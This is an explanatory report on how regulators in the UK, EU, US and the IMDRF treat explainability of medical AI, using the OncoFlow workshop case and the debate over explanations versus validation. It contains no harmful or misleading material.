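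If the product displays explanations, the regulator also needs to know how users interpret them. A comprehension test could show radiologists a heatmap with no red on the left lung and ask whether the left lung is healthy. The right answer is that they can't determine this from the heatmap. A test with few people can easily miss a common misunderstanding. If one in ten radiologists would give the wrong answer, there is a 21% chance that nobody in a group of 15 does. The test should also include cases in which the AI is wrong, because the clinician trials found large differences between reliance on right and wrong outputs.

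### The MHRA workshop and OncoFlow

On 18 March 2025, Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held an online workshop on what different people need from an explanation. It was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency and companies examine real products together. Participants came from industry, clinical practice, regulation, academia and technology. The MHRA does not mention any patients, so its account of what patients want is largely based on the opinions of others.

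The workshop assigned a different need to each group:

- Developers need to understand how their system works so that they can repair it.
- Regulators need proof that the system is safe and effective, and enough detail about its decisions to check this.
- Clinicians need to know whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice.
- Patients need a readable account of how somebody reached a decision about their health.

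Participants thought global explanations suited regulators and local ones suited clinicians. They warned that too much detail could lower people's confidence, while too little could lead to blind trust.

They then discussed OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from a patient's records, using language models and fixed rules. A second model matches those facts to treatments, drawing on sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. The doctors who plan the patient's care receive a summary and a list of options.

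OncoFlow's developers had written an explainability statement, a plain description of how the system works. Participants found that such statements often include too little about how people will use or interpret the information. They suggested a standard template, perhaps endorsed by the MHRA, so readers could compare products. A template would help a regulator notice what a manufacturer has left out, though a complete statement can still describe an inaccurate system.

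The second explanation was a flowchart of the steps from a patient's information to a recommendation. Participants considered it a useful starting point for both routine and complex cases, as long as it showed clearly where data was missing. A medical record may not mention that a patient lives alone or would rather avoid a treatment with severe side effects. Doctors usually learn such things by talking to the patient, and some participants proposed a patient diary to bring this information into the discussion.

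A flowchart of fixed rules can show the actual procedure used to make a decision. If a language model writes the steps, they may be a plausible explanation of the answer rather than a record of how the model reached it. A regulator would need to know which steps come from rules and which from a language model.

The third explanation was a SHAP bar chart of how the wording of clinical reports affected the facts that the system extracted, not how the system chose a treatment. Suppose a report contains the words "no spread to the liver" and the first model wrongly records that the cancer has spread. The chart might correctly show that "spread" and "liver" had the most influence, but the flowchart could still lead through sensible steps to the wrong treatment. To find out how often this happens, someone has to compare the extracted facts with the original reports for many patients.

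Participants noted that SHAP and LIME rely on models of their own, which also need explaining. They saw value in comparing several methods and in checking whether clinicians found the results plausible. These checks can reveal problems but can't show that an explanation is faithful.

The MHRA also lists three problems from its earlier work. First, explanation methods often add another layer that somebody has to interpret rather than showing how the model works, and this can increase the risk of human error. Second, many explanations are too unclear or lack the detail to help. Third, people believe that a model must lose accuracy to become interpretable, which the agency calls a myth. The evidence against this belief is better for tables of data than for images, so a regulator could reasonably ask the maker of a risk calculator why it didn't use a simple model, but should expect a more complicated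 answer from the maker of an X-ray system.

The workshop report's suggestions include separate explainability criteria for each group of users. The report is not formal MHRA policy, and its suggestions create no duties for manufacturers.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules for the UK. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption* (2026), the public broadly supported AI in health care, provided there were strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and openness about when and how staff use it.

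The recommendations on transparency are mostly about notice and documentation. Patients should be told when AI is used in their care, and the public should be able to search for safety information about a specific device, including harmful incidents. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), a law firm's account, adds that manufacturers may have to provide labelling that changes with the product, as well as model cards, which are short structured descriptions of a model's purpose, performance and limits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* also lists recommendations for user-centred design and transparency for device users. None of these accounts mentions a requirement for heatmaps or any other attribution method.

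The Commission puts more weight on evidence of performance. It wants manufacturers to show how a product performs across diverse populations and to keep monitoring this while the product is in use. New models could start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as they are shown to perform well. Accuracy was also the top priority for the 78 members of the public who took part in workshops run by the Health Foundation, a British charity, in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York.

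Responses to an earlier call for evidence supported the same conclusion. Of the respondents, 61% thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more monitoring of products after their release. The call received 761 responses, but respondents chose to take part, so they don't necessarily represent doctors, companies or the public.

Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. This did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) describes the official response as a plan with ten priorities, one of which is transparency and public confidence. Mills & Reeve expect draft guidance on updates to AI devices by December 2026 and a full timetable in spring 2027.

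### What EU law will require

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require manufacturers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Manufacturers will also have to supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

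Article 13 requires less when it comes to explanations. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer could argue that a clear account of accuracy, limits and intended use is enough for a hospital to interpret a score. A hospital could reply that its doctors can't interpret a score of 0.7 for a nodule without knowing what in the image produced it. The manufacturer's reading fits the words "where applicable" better, and the article doesn't specifically require a heatmap or a SHAP chart.

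The 2026 amendments postponed Article 13 along with other high-risk rules, so it will apply from December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from August 2028 to most diagnostic software. The individual right to an explanation in Article 86 follows a separate timetable.

Some manufacturers are still unsure which rules will apply to them. The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe responded that devices combining AI with fixed rules could face legal uncertainty. OncoFlow is one such combination.

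### What American law and guidance say

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is exempt from device regulation. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that suggests treatments from a patient's records might therefore be exempt. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients or analyses medical images, so software that analyses X-rays is still a device however good its explanations are.

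This gives companies a strong reason to include an explanation, whether or not doctors can use it. Suppose a program recommends preventive treatment and displays a SHAP chart with "age: +15 points". A doctor can see that age mattered, but she can't check whether 15 points is right or what population the patient is being compared with. If the program instead cites a guideline and lists the facts that meet its criteria, she can look up both, which gives her a much better basis for an independent review. The condition is set by law, and the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software gives the agency's nonbinding interpretation of it.

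The transparency principles that the FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024 are also advice. They recommend describing how a device reaches an output when this information is available and "easily understood". By that standard, a manufacturer has no reason to add a chart that clinicians misread. The FDA and its partners also suggest disclosing known biases, ways the device can fail, and situations in which a patient's data won't match the data used to develop it. They recommend showing some of this information on screen when it matters. For example, a warning could appear when an X-ray comes from a type of machine that the manufacturer never tested.

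The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives more detail on what manufacturers should submit, including display features and results for subgroups. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, so a company may use another approach that meets the legal requirements.

### The international draft

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of national regulators trying to align their approaches. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (7 April 2026) sets out matters for manufacturers to consider from the first design to the end of a product's use. The draft states that it is neither regulation nor guidance.

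The IMDRF suggests choosing a simpler model where understanding the model is critical. It notes that explainability may reduce performance, and academics at the MHRA workshop also raised this trade-off. It adds that a less explainable model may need more clinical evaluation before clinicians will trust it. If the scientific evidence for the features a model uses is incomplete, a manufacturer may be able to compensate by testing the model on a wide variety of datasets.

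Regulators can reasonably ask for less clinical evidence when a model is simple from the start. Adding heatmaps to a complex model doesn't justify asking for less, because the model is as hard to understand as before and the heatmaps themselves need testing.

The draft also says manufacturers should check that users can interpret a device's outputs and recognise its limits, and should consider foreseeable misuse. If a device supports a human decision, they should consider studies of the person and the AI working together. The IMDRF warns that over-reliance may develop gradually and not appear in early tests. For example, a radiologist who checks every flag in her first week may check few of them after a year without a serious error, so a short study before approval could make a display look safer than it is.

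The IMDRF suggests logging a model's predictions after release, together with any heatmaps or lists of top features. Such a log would let investigators see what was on a doctor's screen before a mistake. It should also record the attribution method, the class it explained and any reference population, because changing any of these could have changed the explanation.

| Document | Status | What it asks for on explanations |
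|---|---|---|
| Article 13 of the EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Outputs that deployers can interpret, and details of any explanation functions where applicable |
| US law on decision-support software | Binding now | A basis that professionals can review, as one condition for an exemption |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software, 2026 | Advice | How the agency interprets that condition |
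| Transparency principles by the FDA and partners, 2024 | Advice | The basis of an output, when available and easily understood |
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Draft advice | A description of display features such as overlays |
| IMDRF draft, April 2026 | Neither regulation nor guidance | Attention to explainability in design, user tests and logs |
| MHRA workshop report, 2025 | Findings, not policy | Criteria for different groups of users |
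| National Commission, September 2026 | Recommendations that the government has accepted | Mainly notice to patients, documentation and safety information |

### Should explanation or validation carry the weight?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that regulators and hospitals should not make explainability a requirement for clinical AI. Their case runs roughly as follows:

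1. People want explanations because they want to know whether they can trust an output for a particular patient.
2. Current methods cannot reliably show this, because a picture can look right when the output is wrong.
3. Such a picture can therefore reassure people when it shouldn't.
4. Testing a system thoroughly, including at hospitals that had no part in its development, measures more directly whether it works.
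5. Testing should therefore carry the weight.

Medicine already accepts some treatments on this basis. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, because studies show it helps. The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues also supports the argument. Its heatmaps were a poor guide to false alarms, while testing at another hospital exposed a serious fault.

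The opposing argument is that performance data shows how often a system failed in the past but not why it might fail on new inputs. For example, suppose the model that relied on a hospital's metal marker is tested on X-rays of 1,000 patients with tumours, and 980 of the X-rays have the marker. The model finds those 980 tumours and scores 98%. It would find none at a hospital that doesn't use the marker, but regulators couldn't tell this from the score.

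Comparing results for images with and without the marker would expose the fault, since the model missed all 20 patients whose images lacked it. But someone must first think of the marker and record which images have it. The best argument for explanations is that they may point to a property nobody had thought to check. For example, a faithful heatmap that highlighted the corner of an image would give an engineer a reason to look there.

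Supporters of validation can reply that the regulator should require tests at more hospitals. How well this works depends on how many hospitals don't use the marker. If 30% don't, the chance that ten randomly chosen hospitals all use it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the tests would almost certainly reveal the fault. If only 2% don't, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the tests would probably miss the fault.

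Monitoring after release could catch problems that these tests miss, but the system may harm patients first. Monitoring also requires correct diagnoses to compare against, which can take years to arrive when a system overlooks a slow-growing cancer. A change in the heatmaps might give an earlier warning, although a single measure pooled over all diseases can hide that change, as happened in the X-ray study.

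The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to using explanations to judge decisions about individual patients, but see some use for them in examining how a system behaves in general. A developer can use a heatmap to form a suspicion, then test it by erasing the marker and measuring the result. The approval would then rest on the measurement. It is harder to say whether explanations help people find enough real faults to justify requiring them, since the same money could pay for tests at more hospitals.

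### A study that could settle it

The clinician trials can't answer that question because they measure decisions about individual patients. A better study would give groups of expert reviewers the same 40 medical AI systems and ask which would fail at hospitals where nobody had tested them. Researchers would then run the systems there and compare the results with the predictions.

| Evidence each group of reviewers receives | What the comparison would show |
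|---|---|
| Ordinary test results | How many failures reviewers predict without explanations |
| Test results and explanations | Whether explanations help them predict more |
| Test results, plus tests at extra hospitals that cost as much as the explanations | Whether the money would do more good there |
| Test results and heatmaps from networks with random weights | Whether reviewers are reassured by pictures that contain no information about the system |

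If Ghassemi and colleagues are right, reviewers who see results from extra hospitals should do best, and meaningless heatmaps should reassure people about as much as real ones. If those who disagree with them are right, reviewers who see explanations should predict failures that the extra hospital results miss, especially those caused by rare conditions.

The researchers would also have to count false alarms. Suppose ten of the 40 systems fail. Reviewers with explanations identify eight of them but also reject 12 of the 30 sound systems. Reviewers with the extra tests identify seven and reject three. Reviewers with explanations would have caught one more dangerous system but kept nine more useful ones from patients. A difference of one system could also be due to chance, so the study would need many reviewers and preferably more systems.

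The choice of AI systems could decide in advance the result of a comparison between heatmaps and ordinary testing. Marks planted in a corner of the image would favour heatmaps, which can point to them, while problems such as a badly chosen threshold would favour ordinary testing, because no heatmap shows them. The fairest choice would be systems that hospitals have used, including some they later had to correct or withdraw.
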